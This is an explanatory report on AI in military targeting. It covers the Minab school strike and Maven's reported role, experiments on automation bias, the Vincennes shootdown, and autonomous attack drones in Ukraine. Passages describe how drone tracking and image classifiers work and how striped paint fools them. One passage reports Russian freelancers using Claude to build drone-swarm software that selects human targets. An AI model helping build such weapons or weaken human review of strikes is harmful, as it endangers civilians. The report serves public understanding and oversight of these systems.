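Both accounts could be true. A commander could see a warning that a file was old, not know what had changed, and still feel sure that the site was a naval base. But if CNN's sources are right, the commanders had a reason to check the site again and did not.

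The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m. When the news reached Minab, school staff called parents to collect their children. One father fetched his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was on his way. Ten minutes after leaving, he heard the explosions.

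Bloomberg's sources say two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The Associated Press could not verify how many missiles struck the school, but it found from satellite images that the attack hit at least five buildings in the compound.

### How many people died?

The most detailed count comes from Airwars, which spent months checking names against open sources. It identified 157 of the dead, including 26 staff and five parents. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian figures vary between reports, and the lowest appears in the Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war*.

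| Who counted | People killed | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 named, 157 to 168 in all | 123 named | Associated Press |
| UN mission | 157 | Not given | EconoTimes |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |
| Bloomberg, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 | Los Angeles Times |
| Iranian authorities | 156 or higher | Not given | Tehran Times |
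| Iranian state media | 168 | Not given | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |

The last two rows may reflect a confusion, because one report gives 168 as the total number of dead and the other gives it as the number of children killed. If 168 children did die, Airwars has been unable to name 45 of them. Counting the dead was difficult because the explosion left many bodies unrecognisable, Iran shut down the internet that day, and families feared punishment for talking to foreign reporters.

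### What did Maven do?

According to the officials, Maven was the link between the old record and the people who reviewed the target. The database already listed the building as military, and nothing published so far shows that Maven's image-recognition software examined the school or classified it as military.

Nobody has explained why the site ranked high enough to be struck on the first day, or said whether the reviewers' screens showed how old the information was. It is also unclear whether Claude, the language model inside Maven, handled the site's record. Military Times reports that Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes. If it drafted one for the school, the lawyers may have read an argument based on the same mistaken record used to select the target.

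The school site was on the target list, so a more accurate missile would still have destroyed it. Some early comments, made before this was reported, assumed that the school had been too close to a real target. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, told Military Times that this closeness was the main problem, though he had no inside knowledge.

### Old intelligence that AI might have corrected

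In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the people who built the target list, not AI, were to blame. He added that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or even an internet search could have revealed the school.

The evidence for the first claim is strong, because the wrong label was years old and an analyst had seen signs of the change. Whether AI would have caught the error depends on what the software compared. According to The Decoder, *The New York Times* reported that the images used were seven years old, so they would date from about 2019, when the playground was already there. A program comparing one of them with an image from 2026 might have found little difference. To find the change, it would have needed a picture from before the wall was built, or a way to detect that the picture did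 not fit the label.

Noticing a mismatch is harder than detecting a new wall. A barracks can also have a football pitch, and the assembly rows marked out in the 2018 image could suit soldiers as well as pupils. The painted walls and play markings were better clues. A search for the school's name or location would have been better still, and software could run one for every target on a list.

The military already had computer-vision tools that could compare images over time. But Albergotti describes a practice in which reviewers requested this analysis only after noticing something odd about a target. It is unclear whether anyone requested it in this case, and if the reviewers trusted the label, they would have had no reason to.

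AI might also have found the analyst's remark, but only if someone had connected the AI to the tool where the remark was stored. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded and directed Project Maven, told Bloomberg there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

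### Staff who expected a warning

Bloomberg's September investigation complicates the claim that AI had nothing to do with the mistake. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven. For reasons that are unclear, these staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence behind a target.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence linked the software to the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that people who use such tools often come to expect things the contract does not cover.

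Palantir's denial could be correct and the officials could still be right about overreliance. The software may have worked as specified while staff wrongly believed it checked the record, so they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. This would be an odd form of automation bias, since they would have been relying on a check that did not exist.

There is no evidence that this belief led to the strike, and no report says that the people who reviewed the school held it. CNN's account also suggests that a warning might not have helped, because commanders had already bypassed the warnings in their databases. Both sides also have an interest in the answer, because Palantir sells the system and officers may find it easier to blame misplaced trust in a tool than a commander's decision to hurry.

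### The missing civilian-harm team

The United States had employed specialists who might have questioned the target. Under Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to Bloomberg. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one.

No one on the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews, which also looked for less dangerous ways to attack, were never mandatory but had become routine.

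Ten minutes is long enough to search the internet for a target and look at a recent image. At that rate, one reviewer would need about 167 hours to check 1,000 targets, while ten reviewers could finish in about 17 hours. The old team could therefore have made at least a basic check in the time available, if commanders had involved it.

*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that, according to current and former officials, the scrapped policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. The officials were judging American operations in general, and Bloomberg says it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about this school.

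The civilian-harm programme might not have corrected the school's military label even without the cuts, because the label had stayed in place throughout the years the programme was running, from 2022. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told the Associated Press that staff already knew the no-strike list was out of date. The office was updating it until the cuts stopped the work. If the work had continued, the list might have included the school by 2026.

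The old record is the best supported of the three explanations, because anyone can compare it with the satellite images. The staff cuts are also well documented, but their effect on this strike is uncertain. The claim about overreliance rests on anonymous accounts of an unpublished inquiry, so it could change the most if the inquiry is published.

### An inquiry still unpublished

By early March an initial military review had found that US forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Central Command then appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to investigate, and the general submitted a report in April. Donald Trump continued to cast doubt on American responsibility. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been involved, but also suggested,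 without evidence, that images of missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". Weapons analysts had identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The mission said the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having done nothing for human rights.

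The secrecy may also slow the military's efforts to learn from the strike. CNN's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved in the strike, while other commanders were still attacking targets in Iran. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace it.

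By October, Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report at least until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would force its release to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, so the 30 days might not start for some time. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and plan to investigate the war themselves, AFP's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure* reports. Later that month, *The Atlantic* noted that the Pentagon had still not explained the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

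### What the military changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven platform since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. The military has also added publicly available information and tightened its rules for updating information on old targets before a strike.

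A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. This supports the argument that AI can help correct stale records, but there are no figures on how many errors the checks miss or how many false alarms they raise.

The changes give Maven much the same function some staff wrongly assumed it already had. Staff now have a better reason to rely on it, which could make them less likely to notice what it misses. Maven also cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases. If it flags another school, someone still has to transfer that information between systems, the step that failed in 2019.

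Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not choose or remove targets by itself and that commanders make the final decision. By every available account, this was already the arrangement in February. People approved the strike on the school without catching the error. The Pentagon has not said how many of the other first-day targets were wrong, or how many mistakes its reviewers found in time, so it is not known how often reviewers catch such errors.

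## Does a person who approves each strike control it?

A person who approves a strike controls it only if they could find out that the target is wrong and would then refuse. The people who reviewed the Minab school as a target could have refused, but they approved it based on an old record. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, because putting a person in front of a machine does not automatically make the machine safer.

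She also describes a case in which human intervention makes things worse. When a US Navy F/A-18 is catapulted off an aircraft carrier, a computer sets the aircraft's angle. Under the flight manual, pilots must stay "out of the loop" and watch, because those who correct the angle by hand are more likely to crash. But catapult launches are much alike and the navy can count how many go wrong, whereas an officer who approves a strike on a truck may never learn who was in it.

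### How long does a reviewer have?

The 1,000 or more targets that US forces struck on the first day of the Iran war work out at one every 86 seconds. But staff can review fixed targets days ahead and several people can work at once, so a more useful figure is the working time available for each check:

time per check = (reviewers × hours each works) / (targets × checks per target)

Suppose 20 people each work 12 hours a day for three days. They have 720 hours between them, or about 43 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If two people must check every target separately, each has about 22 minutes per target. If only four of the 20 review targets while the others build the list, and each target is checked once, the reviewer has less than nine minutes per target.

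The officer who gives final approval has much less time than the staff. One officer approving all 1,000 targets over the same three days would have about two minutes for each. Two minutes may be enough to read a good summary that mentions the staff's doubts, but not to discover doubts that the summary leaves out.

Staff also can't work ahead on a missile launcher they found ten minutes ago. If 50 of the 1,000 targets were found that recently and got three minutes each, while the rest got 43, the average would still be about 41 minutes. The United States does not appear to have published how many people reviewed the first-day targets in Iran, so outsiders can't do this calculation for the real campaign.

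More time helps less if software has already narrowed the choice. In their opinion essay *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) point out that AI can rank and filter information before a person sees it. An officer could spend an hour on the file about the truck at the farm and still miss whatever the software left out. They also warn that commanders who judge a strike's results using the same data that led to it may not notice a mistake even afterwards.

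### The airliner that a crew took for a fighter

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their course, speed and height. The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Department of Defense's inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), does not support the claim that Aegis identified the airliner. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, though it correctly measured that the plane was climbing and recorded a transponder signal of the kind airliners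 send.

The F-14 label probably came from a separate display, where an operator saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code appeared only briefly and may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. The operator had to adjust the equipment by hand to follow a moving aircraft, and apparently had not. He announced an F-14, and others repeated it. When one officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the aircraft remained labeled an F-14.

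Another crew member then began reporting that the plane was descending towards the ship, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him. He later testified that he "had no reason to doubt them."

The crew therefore relied too much on one stray machine reading and then overlooked several accurate ones, so neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion explains the whole case. Medical specialists who assisted the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread whatever doesn't fit. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the inquiry blamed stress and "unconscious distortion of data".

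Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably did not settle the decision, because a plane at that height could still have attacked. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought the adviser's last report "may have been pivotal". The investigators wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from the ship's system, which is a good reason to sometimes trust a machine's data over people's reports of it.

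Lack of time explains only some of the mistakes. The captain had known about the possible threat for about four minutes, and had less than a minute to make the final decision while his ship was firing at gunboats. But his adviser needed only a glance to see that the plane was climbing.

The case also shows how several approvals can rest on one mistake. The adviser trusted the sailors, and the captain trusted the adviser. The captain then asked the regional task force commander to agree to the attack, and the commander agreed without having time to check the report. The inquiry found that the captain and the commander had acted properly given what they knew. Crist issued the adviser a letter of censure, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn. Annett and Giordano worry that AI will divide authority among even more people, because those who design the software also shape the decision.

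The Patriot shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq are a clearer case of relying too much on a machine. The American air-defence missiles hit a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated systems for tracking aircraft and telling friends from enemies. They add that established practice favoured the automated settings. If crews were following that practice, telling them individually to be more sceptical would not have fixed the problem.

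### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn also tested how people use such advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

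In 2022, 9,000 adults in nine countries took the test. People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people who knew a little more and 16% for those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But the figures combine good and bad advice, so they measure reliance rather than error. Few people were near the top of the scale of AI background, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

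In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice, before any advice | 52% | 77% |
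| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but their own counts cast doubt on this. The public sample played 7,020 rounds. Half were easy and about 45% came with AI advice, so about 1,580 rounds were both, almost exactly the 1,592 they counted. The count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, someone who was right, received correct advice and kept their answer would count as having rejected the advice.

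The finding about wrong advice is more reliable. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, so wrong advice probably contradicted their first answer more often and gave them more chances to be misled. They still followed it less than half as often.

It is less clear that training made the difference. West Point selects its cadets, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and the two groups took the test three years apart, before and after chatbots became common. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but neither predicted who would follow bad advice. The test also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no warning. Some Central Command staff reportedly risked this kind of error by expecting Maven to flag old intelligence.

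People relied on the machine much more in a simulated drone war. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian, for about two-thirds of a second each. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, and the participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and its opinions were random.

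When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Their first answers had been right 72% and 65% of the time, but accuracy fell to 54% and 41% after the robot disagreed. When the robot agreed and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right. Online, a plain text box was almost as persuasive as an animated humanoid.

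Some of this behaviour was reasonable, though it rested on a false assumption. The online participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were, and nobody told them how often it was right. It makes sense for a person who is mostly guessing to listen to a better-informed adviser. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures.

The two experiments probably had different results partly because people could check the aircraft against a guide, whereas the symbol in the drone test had disappeared. The tests differed in other ways, so this explanation isn't certain. But an officer who sees only a label and a score is in much the same position as the people in the drone test.

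People may be more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants with a robot adviser often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a count of changed answers, because people may not notice or admit that advice has influenced them. Targeting software also usually presents its output as a fact, such as "ammunition carrier", rather than as moral advice. An officer who would never let a computer decide whether killing is right may still accept a label that makes the strike seem justified.

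### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

The cadet study offers some evidence that training helps, but no experiment described here randomly assigned people to receive training or go without it. An academy could do this by training a random half of a class before the test and the other half afterwards. It should also test how much training is enough. In the nine-country study, people who had heard a little about AI relied on it more than those who had heard nothing, so a one-hour introduction might make officers too trusting.

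Telling users how reliable the software is seems to help some of them. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the two. A general warning is not enough, since most people deferred to the drone-war robot even though it told them it could be wrong. A confidence score can also mislead users, as with the experimental Air Force program that reported high confidence but was usually wrong.

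Better displays might have helped the Vincennes, whose large screens could not show an aircraft's altitude in real time. Crowe recommended looking at ways to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Pentagon promised to modify the displays and introduce psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Both ideas are sensible, but the announcement doesn't show that either worked.

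Another safeguard is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which prompts to think analytically reduced overreliance on AI. They suggest requiring time to deliberate first, or showing the advice only on request. Having people answer first is not enough, because participants in the drone-war experiments did so and usually changed their answer when the robot disagreed.

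A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, but only if both check carefully. Suppose 100 wrong targets reach the reviewers. One careful reviewer who catches 80% of them leaves 20. Four reviewers who each catch only 20%, because they assume the others are checking, leave about 41. They would probably leave more if they all relied on the same outdated record.

The Vincennes case shows that an independent view is valuable, but that the reviewer needs a way to stop a strike and enough time to use it. Another American ship, the USS Sides, tracked the airliner with its own radar. Its captain judged the plane no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship. People in the ship's control room were shouting that it was a commercial flight, but the Vincennes fired within about a minute.

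A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a program's output and verify it independently. This supports asking a reviewer to examine the original image before seeing the software's label. It gives only indirect support to requiring written reasons for each approval, which none of these experiments tested. The reasons would need to be specific enough for a second reviewer to check, such as "two men loaded shells at 17:40" rather than "matches target profile". At three minutes each, writing reasons for 1,000 approvals would take 50 hours.

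Improving the software can make the reviewer's job harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If software is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer may approve dozens of correct targets before seeing a wrong one. An army could test its reviewers by occasionally adding a target it knows is wrong, while blocking any strike on it, and counting how many people approve it. The results would be better evidence of control than the number of signatures on each strike.

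## What happens when the weapon chooses the target?

An autonomous weapon strikes without anyone approving the particular target, so no reviewer can catch a mistake. Armies have used such weapons against incoming missiles for decades. Russia and Ukraine are now testing drones that work in a similar way against targets on the ground, where civilians may be nearby.

### Why armies take the pilot out

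Small attack drones usually send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio, so a drone that loses its link is likely to miss. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian regiment, told Business Insider that operators often lose the signal before impact, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg. The causes include Russian jamming and the drones' design. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal and can lose its connection in a steep dive.

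Onboard software can finish the attack without a link to the pilot. A fibre-optic cable between pilot and drone also defeats radio jamming, but its length limits the drone's range. Jamming is a good reason to automate the last part of the flight but a weaker reason to automate the choice of target, because the pilot can often choose before the link fails. But if jamming begins long before the drone reaches a worthwhile target, the army has to send it to a fixed point or let it search for a target.

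Pilots are also scarce. Suppose each flight lasts ten minutes. If a pilot has to steer the whole way, 20 drones need 20 pilots. If software flies them and a person spends 30 seconds confirming each target, one person can handle all 20, as long as the targets turn up one after another. If all 20 drones find something in the same minute, that person can confirm only two. The commander then has to give up most of the attacks, add operators or attack without confirmation.

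Crews defending a ship against missiles have very little time to act. An anti-ship missile that skims the waves at 300 metres a second may first appear on the ship's radar about 25 kilometres away. The crew then has 83 seconds to detect it, identify it and shoot it down. If the missile flies three times as fast, the crew has 28 seconds.

### From launch to impact

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units already use. The Fourth Law, its manufacturer, flew it without explosives from a field outside Kyiv. The target was a run-down car an employee was driving along a dirt road.

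A pilot flew the drone towards the car with a control stick and selected the car on his video monitor. A red flash showed that the drone's computer had locked on, and he let go of the stick. The drone then flew itself to the car. The computer can fly the last 500 metres, which would take 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour.

A typical tracking program stores what the marked object looks like. In each new video frame, it searches near the object's last position for the best match and measures how far the match is from where it should be in the picture. The drone turns to close the gap, and the program repeats the process many times a second until impact.

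The Fourth Law's computer also runs a neural network, trained on hours of combat footage, that recognises tanks, other vehicles and flying objects. How well such a network works depends partly on how many pixels the target fills. Suppose a camera has a 60-degree field of view and produces an image 640 pixels wide. A truck six metres long fills about three pixels at one kilometre, 11 at 300 metres and 33 at 100 metres. A sharper camera or a narrower lens helps, but a drone still has less detail to go on if it has to choose a target from far away than if it can wait until it is closer.

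### Where guidance becomes selection

In the Kyiv test, the pilot chose the car and the software only followed it. If he had given the drone a stretch of road and the category "car", and the software had picked one, the drone would have been an autonomous weapon. The technical change can be small, because a tracking program follows whatever is inside a box on the image, and either a pilot or a recognition program can draw the box.

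Some drones come close to choosing their own targets. The Hornet's operator selects an object that AI may already have flagged, and the drone then attacks it, according to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*. One person could oversee several drones this way. Some experts think the Hornet can also find and strike targets with no human involvement. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed programme for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the Hornet's strikes. Both claims could be true, since an army can leave that capability switched off.

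A drone can also choose its own target by accident, if its tracking jumps from the truck the pilot chose to a similar one. A carefully designed drone would call off the attack when the vehicle it is tracking becomes a poor match for the chosen truck. That would waste some drones, so developers have to decide how poor a match they will accept.

In June 2025, Ukraine used trucks to smuggle drones close to Russian airbases and said the drones hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine said some of them lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and set off their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. People had planned the attack on those bases, but it is unclear from Ukraine's account whether they had also chosen each aircraft.

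Most Ukrainian systems still automate guidance rather than the choice of target. A National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* called this "task-level autonomy", meaning functions such as tracking, assisted navigation and guidance in the final approach.

### Why missile defence is easier

The Phalanx, a gun that protects American and allied warships, has selected its own targets since the 1980s. Its radar measures the speed and course of approaching objects, and when the crew switches it to automatic, it fires at anything that meets its criteria. It is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, but a limited one, because it stays on the ship, it has a short range, and the crew can switch it off.

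Its task is also simpler than finding an army truck. Radar can measure speed and direction directly, and few civilian objects fly fast and low towards a warship. Software that looks for army trucks has to identify them by appearance, and civilians drive similar trucks.

Automatic defences still make mistakes, as the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq showed. In 1991 the Phalanx on the USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

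Ukraine now has interceptor drones to counter Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at its cities. The defence ministry said in June that an operator selects the Shahed and gives the order, and the interceptor then carries out most of the remaining steps, according to Outlook India. There is a good case for automating the selection too, because a Shahed has no crew and no civilian use. The interceptor would still have to avoid other aircraft, and debris could fall on people.

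### How much does onboard guidance help?

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the middle of each range, an army needs about seven drones per hit without it and fewer than two with it. CSIS adds that the strikes are not very precise, and that Ukrainian forces expect them to land within a "reasonable radius".

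Few drones had such guidance when CSIS published those figures in March 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) put the number at about 10,000, or 0.5% of the total, though it may have been much higher. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted the guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year. If half a fleet hits 75% of the time and the other half 15%, the average is 45%, three times the rate for unguided drones.

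These gains come from guiding the drone, so an army can get most of them while a person still chooses the target. No comparable hit rate appears to be public for drones that choose their own ground targets. The Ukrainian drone maker estimates that automatic targeting recognises fewer than half of his company's targets, which suggests the rate would be lower. If a drone recognised half the targets it passed and hit 75% of those, it would hit about 38% overall.

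### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, *New Scientist* reported that fully autonomous Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of Aero Center, the company whose director gave the "fewer than half" estimate. He spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

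Kokhanovskyy said ten quadcopters went to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, to attack whatever their software recognised. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom reports that they flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes before switching to full autonomy. Operators could not see the drones' video or intervene. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

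No video of the attack exists, so the claim that the drones killed these soldiers rests on what the operators of the piloted drones saw afterwards. This is weak evidence, because artillery and other drones also kill people on that front line. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and may gain from making them sound effective, but he also has a reason not to invent such a test, because Ukraine's defence ministry does not allow full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says in its first sentence that he "confirmed" the killings, but later adds "if true".

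Even if his account is correct, it provides little evidence of how well the drones worked. Ten drones hit three targets at most, but nobody has said how many targets were in the area or what the other drones did. Glavcom reports that Anthony King, a war researcher at the University of Exeter, thinks human control is still more effective. The ministry's rule could also explain why Ukraine did not repeat the test.

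Kokhanovskyy also said that the drones would kill "everything" they saw. Taken literally, that includes medics and surrendering soldiers. This would be less dangerous to civilians on a stretch of front line they had left than in a town, but he gave no public evidence that anyone had checked whether any remained.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48. On 24 August, *The New York Times* reported that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators had concluded that the drone was choosing its own target.

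Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* describes a drone that failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Russian operators are believed to have sent it towards a petrol station, where its software was to pick the exact point to hit, probably a propane tank.

The investigators relied on several kinds of evidence, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out. They do not all support the same conclusion.

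| What investigators reported | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody was steering the drone | It could have followed a programmed route to a fixed point |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | The drone could run image recognition | The computer might have been there only for navigation |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could find its way by comparing them with its camera view | Navigation does not involve choosing a target |
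| Code listing the kinds of object to attack | The software could choose a target | Whether it chose one on this flight, and which |

The code is the strongest evidence of autonomous targeting, but outsiders must rely on the Ukrainian experts' description of it. Reporters from *The New York Times* saw two other drones that had failed to explode and photographed the computers inside. Nvidia confirmed that the computers were its product, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and Russia has not publicly confirmed the investigators' account. A recording of the camera's view and the object the software marked would settle whether the targeting was autonomous, but nobody appears to have published one.

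Some reports made the finding sound more certain than it was. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, Bondar said that if the findings were confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* omitted that condition.

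Nothing published suggests that the software mistook the victims or the building for a propane tank. The drone hit a wall it should have flown over, which could also happen to a drone flying a fixed route. The deaths are poor evidence that machines misidentify targets. They are better evidence of the risk taken by the people who sent the drone, because blowing up propane tanks at a petrol station could kill bystanders even if the software worked perfectly.

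Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July that Ukraine was testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests.

Small teams can also write much of the software. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Russian freelancers had used Claude to develop a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* says the developers trained a program on combat footage to sort targets into "friendly" and "enemy". If those were the only categories, the program had none for civilians. The team loaded software onto real circuit boards, but it is unclear whether they flew a drone with it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian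 freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* (2026).

### How machine vision fails

In June 2026, photographs showed Russian trucks painted with black-and-white stripes. Ukrainian drones were attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, and experts told RFE/RL that the paint was meant to confuse the drones' software. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the stripes put the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the software learned from. A person can easily recognise a striped truck, he said, but developers would need thousands of pictures of striped trucks to retrain the software, and the Russians could then change the pattern.

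Unfamiliar objects can also cause false alarms. Many image classifiers produce a raw score *z* for each category they know and convert the scores into percentages:

confidence in category *i* = *e*^(*zᵢ*) / (sum of *e*^(*zⱼ*) over all categories *j*)

The percentages always add up to 100, even if the object belongs to none of the categories. Suppose a program can only label objects as tanks, army trucks or buses, and it gives an ambulance scores of 1, 4 and 1. It will label the ambulance an army truck with 91% confidence. Developers can add a category for everything else, but they cannot collect pictures of everything a drone might encounter.

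Software that misses a striped military truck does no harm to civilians, but if developers respond by making it accept a wider range of trucks as targets, it may accept more civilian ones too. Military and civilian trucks share the roads Ukraine is attacking. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that software trained to find military buses should not extend the category to school buses.

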